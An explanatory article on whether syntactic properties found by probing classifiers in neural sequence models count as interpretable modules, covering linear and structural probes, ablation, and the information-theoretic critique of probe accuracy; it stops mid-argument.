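# Whether modularity found by probes in neural sequence models counts as interpretability

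## What probes look for in a sequence model

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal activity. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes while it processes text, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from those numbers. Linguists and computer scientists have used probes largely to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech, number, tense, and the links between verbs and their subjects. The probes often succeed, sometimes using only a few neurons or a single layer. Some researchers conclude that the network contains a part devoted to syntax that people can locate and understand. Others object that the probe may have learned the grammar on its own, or found a pattern that plays no role in what the network does.

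### Hidden states and the number of "keys"

A sequence model is a neural network that processes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. Its basic units are neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs according to a set of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (Linzen and Baroni, 2020, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*). Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the error. A language model is trained to predict the next token.

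A hidden state is the vector for a token at a given layer or time step. Recurrent networks, the best known of which is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), read from left to right and update a single hidden state after every word, so that one vector has to hold everything about the earlier words that the network will use later. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, compute a hidden state for every token at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the states at earlier positions, so information about the earlier words doesn't have to fit into one vector.

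In a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. Choosing the right verb form takes two syntactic concepts (categories or relations from grammar): grammatical number, which is singular or plural, and the relation between a verb and its subject. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used such sentences to test whether a network can predict, from the words before the verb, whether the verb will be singular or plural. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an agreement attractor.

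The attractors matter because most English sentences are easy. An LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on this task made errors in only 0.83 percent of cases, but a version that received only the common nouns, in order, still erred in just 4.2 percent. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was about 6 percent and the nouns-only version's was 46.4 percent.

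In 2016 an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases of subject-verb agreement. Two years later Kristina Gulordava and her colleagues got high agreement accuracy from next-word training alone, in four languages. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), researchers now almost take grammatical output for granted, though models still make agreement errors in complex structures. Researchers still test agreement, usually with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". A recent variant in *Learning from Context* (2026) changes only "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" and checks whether the preferred verb becomes "are".

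A language model computes its prediction for the word after "the keys to the cabinet" from the hidden state at "cabinet". If it reliably prefers "are" after this phrase and "is" after "the key to the cabinet", that state must differ between the two cases by the last layer. The model's output doesn't show where the difference arises or what form it takes.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for number, a researcher collects many sentence beginnings like "The keys to the cabinet", labels each one singular or plural according to its subject, and runs them all through the model. For each beginning the researcher stores the hidden state *h* at the last word. The probe consists of a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*, and its score for a hidden state is *w*·*h* + *b*. A positive score means plural, a negative one singular. A logistic function turns the score into a probability,

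p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

and the fitting procedure adjusts *w* and *b* until these probabilities match the labels as closely as they can. Because the score is a weighted sum of the neurons, this is a linear probe. Then comes the test, on sentences that played no part in the fitting. If accuracy is high there, number is decodable from the hidden states by a linear probe.

Training a probe changes only *w* and *b*, while the model's weights stay frozen. In the 2016 experiment, the last hidden state also fed a logistic classifier, but training adjusted the whole network along with the classifier, so the result showed what an LSTM can learn when it is trained on agreement.

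In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of this kind on Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million weights. They used sentences from the 2016 collection, each with between one and four attractors. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.93 on held-out sentences by roughly step 1,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps. Always guessing the more common grammatical number would give 0.669. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb, and no hidden state, reached 0.847. It probably did so well because every sentence in the set contains an attractor, so a singular last noun hints that the subject is plural. The hidden state therefore raises accuracy only from 0.847 to 0.93.

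Researchers who claim that something is decodable also have to name the kind of probe. The words "The keys to the cabinet" determine the number of the subject, so a powerful enough classifier could work it out from the words alone, and no later layer can contain more information about the sentence than the words did. Alain and Bengio (2016) made this point about image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of their linear probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. The later layers had no new information about the image, but they had put it into a form that a simple classifier could use.

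Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probes" for these classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which must not disturb what they measure. In the same year, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied the idea to language. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of a recurrent translation system with no built-in syntax, to find out what syntax it had learned. Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method one year further back, to work by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues on static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, list "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier" and "decoding" beside "probing" as names for the technique in the older literature.

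### A hidden state with two neurons

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but two are enough to show that finding a property with a probe and finding a part of the network are different achievements. Let *n* be +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. Let *t* be +1 for present tense and −1 for past. Suppose the hidden state is

*h* = *n*(1, 1) + *t*(1, −1).

The first neuron then has the value *n* + *t* and the second *n* − *t*. The table shows the four possible states and how each changes under two kinds of damage.

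| Number *n* | Tense *t* | Hidden state | Neuron 1 set to zero | Direction (1, 1) removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (plural) | +1 (present) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| +1 (plural) | −1 (past) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 (singular) | +1 (present) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |
| −1 (singular) | −1 (past) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Neither neuron alone is enough to determine number. The subject is plural when neuron 1 is 2 and singular when it is −2, but when neuron 1 is 0 it could be either. With the four cases equally common, the best guess from this neuron is right three times in four. The sum of the two neurons is always 2*n*, so a linear probe with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = 0 never makes a mistake about number. The difference between the neurons is 2*t*, which gives tense just as reliably.

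Ablation means removing a neuron, a direction or a weight to see what the model can no longer do. Setting neuron 1 to zero turns the plural present and the singular past into the same vector, (0, 0), so both number and tense are lost in those two cases. Anyone who ran only this experiment would conclude that the two properties depend on one shared mechanism. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead subtracts *n*(1, 1), the part of *h* that lies along that direction, and leaves *t*(1, −1). This erases number, but the difference between the neurons still gives tense in all four cases.

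A network can spread a concept over several neurons instead of representing it in one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example in which "noun", "singular" and "animal" each start with their own neuron. A change of coordinates then spreads each concept over all three neurons without changing the network's outputs, as long as the operations involved are linear. The paper adds that nonlinear functions somewhat favour aligning concepts with single neurons, but that many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

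### Neurons, subspaces and subnetworks

The idea of a module came to this field from psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems that work fast, automatically and largely without access to a person's other knowledge. He also expected each system to break down in its own characteristic way, and could draw on lesion studies, in which neurologists infer what a part of the brain does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Losing one ability while keeping another is weak evidence for separate systems, since the surviving ability may just be the easier of the two. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms function A but not B, and damage to part B harms B but not A. In the textbook case, some stroke patients understand far more than they can say,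 while others speak fluently but understand little.

Research on neural networks still uses lesions to test for modularity but has dropped most of the other criteria. In probing, a module is a part of a network that serves one function and can be removed without harming other functions. Researchers also have to choose what counts as a part, and three choices are common.

The part may be a set of neurons, which is the easiest kind to find and describe. In one LSTM, for example, two neurons track singular and plural. The toy network has no module of this kind.

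A module may also be a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of hidden states that need not line up with single neurons. The toy network is perfectly modular in this sense. It loses only number when (1, 1) is removed and only tense when (1, −1) is removed, which is a double dissociation. Linear probes are a natural source of candidate subspaces because their trained weights pick out directions. Wang and colleagues obtain one direction for a property with two values, and 15 for their 16 parts of speech. They warn that a subspace found this way can include things that merely correlate with the property and can miss nonlinear structure.

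The third answer is a subnetwork, a subset of the weights. Suppose the toy hidden state comes from two input units. The number unit has the value *n* and connects to both neurons with weight 1, and the tense unit has the value *t* and connects to them with weights 1 and −1. Deleting the number unit's two connections removes number from the hidden state but leaves tense intact, and both neurons keep working. In a real model, researchers can search for such a subset by learning a mask that switches off individual weights. Belinkov cites a probe by Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush that works this way.

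The same network can lack modules among its neurons but have them among its directions and its weights, so whether it is modular depends on which parts one considers.

### Four claims about a syntax module

A statement like "the model has an interpretable syntax module" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim based on probing is that a syntactic property can be decoded from the model's representations. The evidence for this claim is held-out accuracy and a check on how much the probe could have learned by itself, such as a control task with arbitrary labels.

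A stronger claim is that the model uses what the probe finds. A model uses a representation when changing it changes the model's output in the way one would expect from its content. If the hidden state at "cabinet" represents a plural subject and a researcher flips it to singular, the preferred verb should change from "are" to "is". A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and ablation is one kind. A model may not use information even if a probe can decode it perfectly. If the next layer of the toy network computes only the difference between the two neurons, a probe can still find number, but the output does not depend on it. Something similar happens in practice. Solinsky and Pakhomov broke down the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into lists of simpler features, and found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered.

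Calling part of a model a module also implies that the part is separate. Number may be at least partly decodable from neuron 1, and the model may use that neuron, but the neuron is still not a number module because ablating it also impairs tense. Evidence of separateness has to come from a double dissociation, in which ablating one part impairs number but not tense, and ablating another impairs tense but not number. That result would support a module for number but not one for syntax, since tense is also part of grammar. Support for a syntax module would require a double dissociation between syntax as a whole and something else, such as word meaning.

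The most demanding claim is that we understand how the network works. The formula for the toy hidden state is transparent, but it leaves out the hard part, which is how the network came to take *n* from "keys" and not from "cabinet". Solinsky and Pakhomov propose that in transformers, the subject noun's vector carries a mark for its number, attention copies that mark to the last word before the verb, and the output layer then raises the probability of matching verbs. Their interventions on Pythia-70M fit this account, and they report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the reverse effect. The corresponding singular features had much less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular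 as the default, so number would be closer to 1 and 0 than to the +1 and −1 of the toy case. A linear probe separates the two values equally well under either scheme, so its accuracy could not have shown which one the model has.

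## The view that readable structure is enough

Many researchers treat a successful probe as a finding about the model in its own right. If a simple probe can decode a syntactic concept, they conclude that the model encodes it. They would also call the model interpretable to that extent, since a person can now translate part of its internal state into grammatical terms.

The argument for this view is that a probe would be unlikely to recover grammatical structure if the model had learned no grammar. A language model is trained without parse trees or labels for subjects and verbs, at least in its basic training, and it could arrange the values in its hidden states in any way that lowers its error. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of those values, so it can't search a long sentence for the subject. If the sum still predicts the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) in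 new sentences with new words, the model has probably already found the subject and stored its number in an orderly way. This inference holds only if easier cues, such as the number of the last noun, don't explain the result.

### Two ways to solve nested arithmetic

Probes can also help researchers choose between rival accounts of what a network does. To do this, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks to evaluate spelled-out arithmetic expressions such as "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )". The network receives one word or bracket at a time and has to give the value at the end. These expressions are nested, as sentences are, but unambiguous, so the researchers could write down exactly what a network would have to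 remember at each step if it followed a particular strategy.

They considered two strategies. Under the recursive strategy, the network works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the network stores the unfinished result and starts again from zero, and when the bracket closes, it combines the two results. Under the cumulative strategy, the network keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It also has to track whether it is adding or subtracting, because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside.

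| Last number received | Recursive strategy: value of the current bracket | Cumulative strategy: running total |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | −1 |
| (all brackets closed) | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the same final answer, −1, so the network's answers can't show which one it follows. But after "three", a network using the recursive strategy should hold −1, and one using the cumulative strategy should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each sequence of values from the hidden states of their best network, a gated recurrent unit (a close relative of the LSTM) with only 15 neurons. They tested the probes on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, longer than any the network had seen in training. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one.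 Another probe predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, with an accuracy of 0.93 on these long expressions and at least 0.98 on those with up to five numbers.

Both hypotheses were tested with the same kind of probe on the same hidden states, so the probe's learning ability is less likely to explain the gap than it would be to explain a single high score. One target could still be easier to fit than the other. In her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) recommends comparing hypotheses this way.

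The cumulative account didn't fit the results perfectly. In its original form, the strategy stores the current sign at every opening bracket, which should make expressions that begin with several brackets, such as "( ( ( 3 − 1 ) + 5 ) − 4 )", hard. But the probes did very well on these and poorly on expressions with many brackets at the end. To explain this, Hupkes proposed in the dissertation that the network stores something only when a bracket follows a minus. New probes supported this proposal. They could recover whether the current word lay inside the scope of a minus, and how many brackets had to close before that scope ended.

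The same experiments show that a probe's weights can mislead someone looking for modules. When Hupkes set all but one of the weights to zero in the probe for the scope of a minus, the remaining neuron was enough for almost perfect accuracy, both in the gated recurrent unit and in an LSTM. The full probe had large weights on several neurons, which suggests a distributed representation.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

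Natural language has no reference answers for what a network should remember at each word, but linguists have drawn parse trees for many thousands of sentences. In a dependency tree, every word except the main verb links to the word it depends on. In "The old keys rust", "keys" depends on "rust", and "the" and "old" depend on "keys". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "old" and "rust" are two links apart. The distances determine the tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are the links.

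Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used this fact to look for whole trees in hidden states. Their structural probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the hidden state *h* of each word. The squared distance between two words after the transformation,

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²,

should equal their distance *d*(*i*, *j*) in the tree. The fitting procedure chooses *B* to make the total error

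Σ (1/*n*²) Σ |*d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²|

as small as possible. The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence of *n* words, and the outer one over all sentences in the training corpus.

Suppose a model has four neurons and gives the four words of the example these hidden states: "the" is (1, 0, 0, 5), "old" is (0, 1, 0, 1), "keys" is (0, 0, 0, 3) and "rust" is (0, 0, 1, 5). The first three neurons encode the tree and the fourth encodes something unrelated. A matrix *B* that keeps only the first three values gives the following distances.

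| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, old | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| the, keys | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| the, rust | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| old, keys | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| old, rust | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| keys, rust | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The researcher turns distances into a tree by connecting the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. This procedure finds all three correct links after the transformation but only two before it, when it starts by wrongly linking "the" and "rust".

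The usual score is the unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the share of links in the human parse that the recovered tree also contains, ignoring their direction and grammatical label. In the example, UUAS is 3/3 with *B* and 2/3 without it. Linking each word to the next would also give 2/3, so a score around that level is not evidence of syntax here.

The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. Each link can have length 1 and run at right angles to all the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't represent even this small tree. "The", "old" and "rust" would each have to lie at distance 1 from "keys" and at distance 2 from one another, so "keys" would have to be halfway between every two of them, which is impossible for three separate points. In a blog post, *Finding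 Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

Distances don't determine which word in a linked pair depends on the other. The dependent word is the one deeper in the tree, so a second matrix transforms each word's vector to make its squared length match the word's depth, which is 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys" and 2 for "the" and "old".

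Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo, a recurrent model, and for BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. They found none for their baselines, one of which used the vectors that ELMo computes for each word before it takes the context into account. The matrix is therefore unlikely to have simply learned to parse from the words.

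A small demonstration in Hewitt's post connects the probe to subject-verb agreement. He took four sentences with a singular subject and put more and more plural nouns between the subject and the verb. In the space that the probe found in layer 16 of BERT-large, the subject and verb stayed close together, even after he changed the verb to the incorrect plural form. BERT was therefore probably not just pairing words of the same number. However, the recovered trees contained mistakes that a competent parser would not make, including links between "the" and a verb. Hewitt also points out that the verb was part of BERT's input here, whereas in the usual agreement test the model has to predict it.

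The probe's success also depends on which annotation scheme supplies the trees it has to match. In "the keys lie on the table", some linguists attach "on" to the verb and "table" to "on", while others attach "table" directly to the verb and "on" to "table". This choice changes the number of links between words, and therefore the best *B*. A high UUAS is therefore evidence that the hidden states fit one annotation scheme, which may not be the one that best describes the model. Other researchers have used nonsense words to test whether the probe relies partly on word meanings.

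### Stages across BERT's layers

In 2019, Ian Tenney and his colleagues used probes to find where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information appear. They gave each probe only the vectors for one or two stretches of text, such as a verb and one of its arguments. The probe then had to predict a label, such as a part of speech, a dependency relation, a semantic role (who did what to whom) or whether two phrases refer to the same thing. These labels usually depend on the rest of the sentence, which the probe had no access to, so BERT must already have moved the relevant information into those vectors.

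One of their measures was the gain from adding each layer. They trained one probe on the lowest layer, another on the lowest two layers, and so on up. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement that comes with layer ℓ, the expected layer for a task is

Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

an average of the layer numbers in which layers with larger gains count for more. Parts of speech came out lowest, then parsing, then semantic roles, then coreference. This is the order in which engineers used to arrange separate programs for processing text, each working on the output of the one before. BERT seemed to have rediscovered the traditional pipeline without anyone teaching it.

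If this reading were right, probes would have revealed a kind of modularity, with each layer or group of layers handling one level of analysis. But an average can suggest separate stages where there are none. Suppose the score for one property rises by 6 points at layer 1, 2 at layer 2 and 2 at layer 5, while the score for another rises by 4, 4 and 2 points at the same layers. Their expected layers are 2.0 and 2.2, which places the second property later, although both scores rise at the same three layers.

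Jingcheng Niu and colleagues disputed the pipeline reading in 2022. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, cite their work for the view that representations change gradually from layer to layer, and that the changes for different kinds of information overlap. That view is compatible with everything the probes could decode, but it removes the support for treating a layer, or a block of layers, as a syntax module.

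### What the literature adds up to

*The Grammar of Transformers* is a systematic review of 337 articles on what transformer language models know about syntax, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025. In 85 percent of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues examined, researchers reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 studies that reported where probing worked best, the middle layers were the most common location, though researchers usually described syntax as stronger there and didn't claim that it was absent elsewhere.

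Agreement among so many studies is hard to dismiss, and the review concludes that these models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. It also warns that the success rate may partly reflect publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones. The evidence is also narrow, since BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results in the database and 69 percent of the articles test only English.

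Probing studies report success about equally often for the kinds of grammar that models handle well and for those they handle badly. This finding is more awkward for the view that readable structure is enough, because models handle some kinds of grammar much better than others. On BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, median accuracy is above 85 percent for every kind of agreement but below 75 percent for several phenomena in which syntax and meaning interact, such as the rules for what "himself" can refer to or where words like "ever" may appear.

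Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing alone doesn't reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are, or whether the model uses them. The comparison is fairly coarse, because they recorded only whether each study reported success, mixed results or failure. A probe that barely beat its baseline and one that made no mistakes could both count as successes, so the tally may miss differences in decodability. Still, the published successes are of little help in predicting which constructions a model will get wrong.

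The review counts 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and links the drop to Belinkov's critique of probing. Only 19 percent of all the studies in the database intervene on the model.

### Grammaticality as a direction

Two studies from 2026 apply simple probes to newer models and to a property of whole sentences, their grammaticality. A model's probabilities are an unreliable guide to this property. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so it is almost certainly more likely than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. A good model of what people write should therefore give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues investigate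 whether the hidden states nevertheless distinguish grammaticality from likelihood.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard parsed corpus, and from Project Gutenberg books. They made damaged copies by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. A language model used as a judge classified about 94 percent of a sample of these copies as ungrammatical. A logistic probe then learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. The researchers did this for six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 9 billion weights, none of which had received the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

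Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, covered more models with an even simpler probe. Their 25 models range from 14 million to 14 billion weights. For each one they averaged the final-layer hidden states of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical).

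The probe consists only of the resulting direction θ. It classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ·*h* is positive, where *h* is the sentence's hidden state minus the average state for that token.

Both groups tested their probes on constructions that were not in the training data. Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained their probe on errors such as random insertions and shuffles, which natural errors rarely resemble. It still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did on three English benchmarks, including BLiMP. Li and Kim fitted their direction on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences. It succeeded on 13.4 percent of these sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94 percent in Qwen3-14B.

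Li and Kim also fitted each probe on a single set and tested it on the others. Excluding tests where both sets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But the probes were more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the direction is partly specific to the kind of error. As a control, the researchers took hidden states from the token just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair are still equally grammatical, and the probes detected no difference there.

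The study sets a low bar for success: a probe's accuracy must be significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and at least 5 percentage points higher on average. The five models with the strongest results averaged 66.6 percent accuracy in English, where guessing would give 50 percent. The direction is real and quite general, but it misclassifies about one sentence in three.

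The grammaticality probe apparently measures something other than how probable a sentence is. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but the largest drop in accuracy in any model was about 3 points. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found only weak to moderate rank correlations, from 0.09 to 0.47, between probe scores and sentence probabilities. The hidden states also contain information about probability, since a separate linear regression explained between half and three quarters of its variation.

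Plausibility is harder to separate from grammar. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one described a plausible event, the probe of Wang, Qiu and colleagues was substantially worse than the models' probabilities at picking the plausible one, as a probe for grammar should be. Li and Kim found some overlap. Their probes fitted on grammaticality succeeded in 11.2 percent of tests on other properties, such as plausibility, truth or how easily a reader can picture the sentence, compared with 55.9 percent of tests on different sets of grammatical contrasts.

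To find out how much the overlap matters, Li and Kim removed it. If φ is the direction for one of the other properties, then

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

is what remains of the grammaticality direction once the part along φ is gone. The new probe worked almost as well as the old one. When they instead subtracted the average direction from other grammaticality probes, the probe failed, so the procedure can destroy a signal when the two directions share one. They conclude that the original direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability, and that grammaticality dominates.

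The results across languages are more uneven. Wang, Qiu and colleagues applied their English-trained probe to six other languages and measured how often it scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one (chance is 0.5). For Gemma-2-9B the figure was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.70 in Japanese, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the model's probabilities. In Llama-3.2-1B the probe did no better than the probabilities in Japanese, and on Dutch minimal pairs the probabilities did better in all four models tested. Li and Kim saw little loss when they moved from English to other languages in the Llama models but a large loss in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Only some models therefore seem to develop a shared direction for grammaticality, perhaps depending on the mix of languages in their training text.

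Neither study has found a grammaticality module. Wang, Qiu and colleagues got good results on BLiMP from as few as 0.01 percent of a model's neurons, about ten of them. Randomly selected neurons also gave results well above chance, though the chosen ones did better, especially when the selections were very small. The information is available in many places, and finding a small readable set does not prove that the rest of the network lacks it.

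### Why linear probes, and what their users concede

Defenders of this approach prefer linear probes because the success of a more powerful probe is harder to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model for the arithmetic task because they wanted the probe to extract information the network had already computed, without carrying out complex computations itself. Hupkes later wrote in the dissertation that when only a complicated probe succeeds, researchers can't easily tell whether the network represented the information or the probe derived it.

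A linear probe also produces a definite result that researchers can manipulate. Li and Kim, for example, could subtract other properties from their direction because their probe was a single vector. A network's next operation usually begins with weighted sums of the current hidden state, so the network could easily use information that a linear probe can extract, although this doesn't show that it does.

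A linear probe can miss structure that the model represents. Li and Kim got lower accuracy than Wang, Qiu and colleagues, and they attribute this partly to their simpler probe and partly to not searching for the best layer. They leave open whether the model has no representation of the constructions on which their probes failed or has one that a single direction can't capture, so a failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

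The people who developed these methods mostly accept that a successful probe leaves much unsettled. In his post on the structural probe, Hewitt writes that a probe can't establish whether a model has learned a phenomenon. It answers only the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes the phenomenon in a way that this probe can extract. Critics base a broader objection on the fact that hidden states add no information to the words. Hupkes adds that probes can only confirm or reject ideas the researcher already has. If the network follows a strategy nobody has thought of, no probe will test for it.

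The most important concession is that a model may not use the information a probe finds in it. Hupkes says that even with a very simple probe it may be difficult to tell whether the extracted information affects the model's behaviour, and recommends interventions to find out. Tenney and his colleagues wrote that finding a linguistic pattern in BERT doesn't tell us how BERT uses it. Li and Kim suggest that some of the grammatical information in the hidden states may never reach the model's output probabilities. They haven't yet connected their direction to any representation of sentence structure, and they don't know how a model comes to place a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other.

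## The view that probe accuracy says little about the model

Hidden states add no information to the words of a sentence, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) base a general argument on this fact in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that the hidden states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so if the aim of probing is to measure that information, researchers know the answer before they train a probe.

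### The mutual-information argument

Information theory has a standard measure of how much one thing tells us about another, called mutual information. Let *T* be a property such as the number of the subject, and let *R* be the representation, meaning the hidden states. The entropy of *T*,

H(*T*) = −Σ p(*t*) log₂ p(*t*),

is the uncertainty about *T*, in bits, before anyone looks at *R*. The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference between them:

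I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on the sentence *S* can add information about *T*, so I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*). A calculation can lose information. If a network gave "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" the same hidden states, nobody could tell from those states whether the subject was singular or plural. But if no two sentences share a representation, one can in principle calculate *S* from *R*. The inequality then applies in the other direction too, so I(*T*; *R*) = I(*T*; *S*).

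In a collection of sentence beginnings like these, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, the entropy of number is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The words determine the subject's number, so I(*T*; *S*) is also 1 bit. A trained language model that keeps the sentences distinct therefore scores 1 bit, and so does the same network before training, when its weights are still random, if it also keeps them distinct. A cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, turning "keys" into "lfzt", scores 1 bit too, so mutual information can't distinguish a model that has learned grammar from a scrambled copy of the text.

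### Whether different sentences get different hidden states

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption that no two sentences share a representation. They argued that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences would be extraordinarily unlikely to share one.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which read from left to right and include most current language models, but not BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues used. The distance between the hidden states of two texts is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing on. The distance is not zero everywhere, because for any two different texts one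 can construct weights that separate them. The proof also shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't push the weights onto that set. Different texts therefore get different hidden states with probability one, even at the last token alone. This holds before training, as the example of the untrained network requires, and after it.

The same researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no two with the same last hidden state in any model they tested. They wrote an algorithm that recovers the text by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn until the model produces the recorded hidden state. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, without error.

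The proof treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that some long sequences that differ only in how often the last token repeats have almost identical final states, which rounding can make identical. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no cases of different inputs producing the same state at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The premise looks safe for short, ordinary sentences.

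### Why the critics want the best possible probe

Researchers can't compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit for it. Let H_q(*T* | *R*) be the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it assigns to the correct label. Then

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*).

If a probe for number always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits and the estimate is 0.85 bits. A better probe that always assigns 0.99 gives an estimate of 0.99 bits. The true value is 1 bit, so the first probe's 0.15-bit shortfall is due to the probe and not the model.

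Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. This contradicts both the usual preference for linear probes and the use of control tasks to penalise probes that can memorise arbitrary labels. Other researchers had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe that learns to predict a linguistic property *T* from a representation *R* estimates the mutual information between them.

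To put a score in context, they compare the representation with a simplified version of itself. A control function **c** takes the hidden state and keeps only part of what it contains. Theirs recovers the word from its hidden state and replaces it with a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is

G = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; **c**(*R*)).

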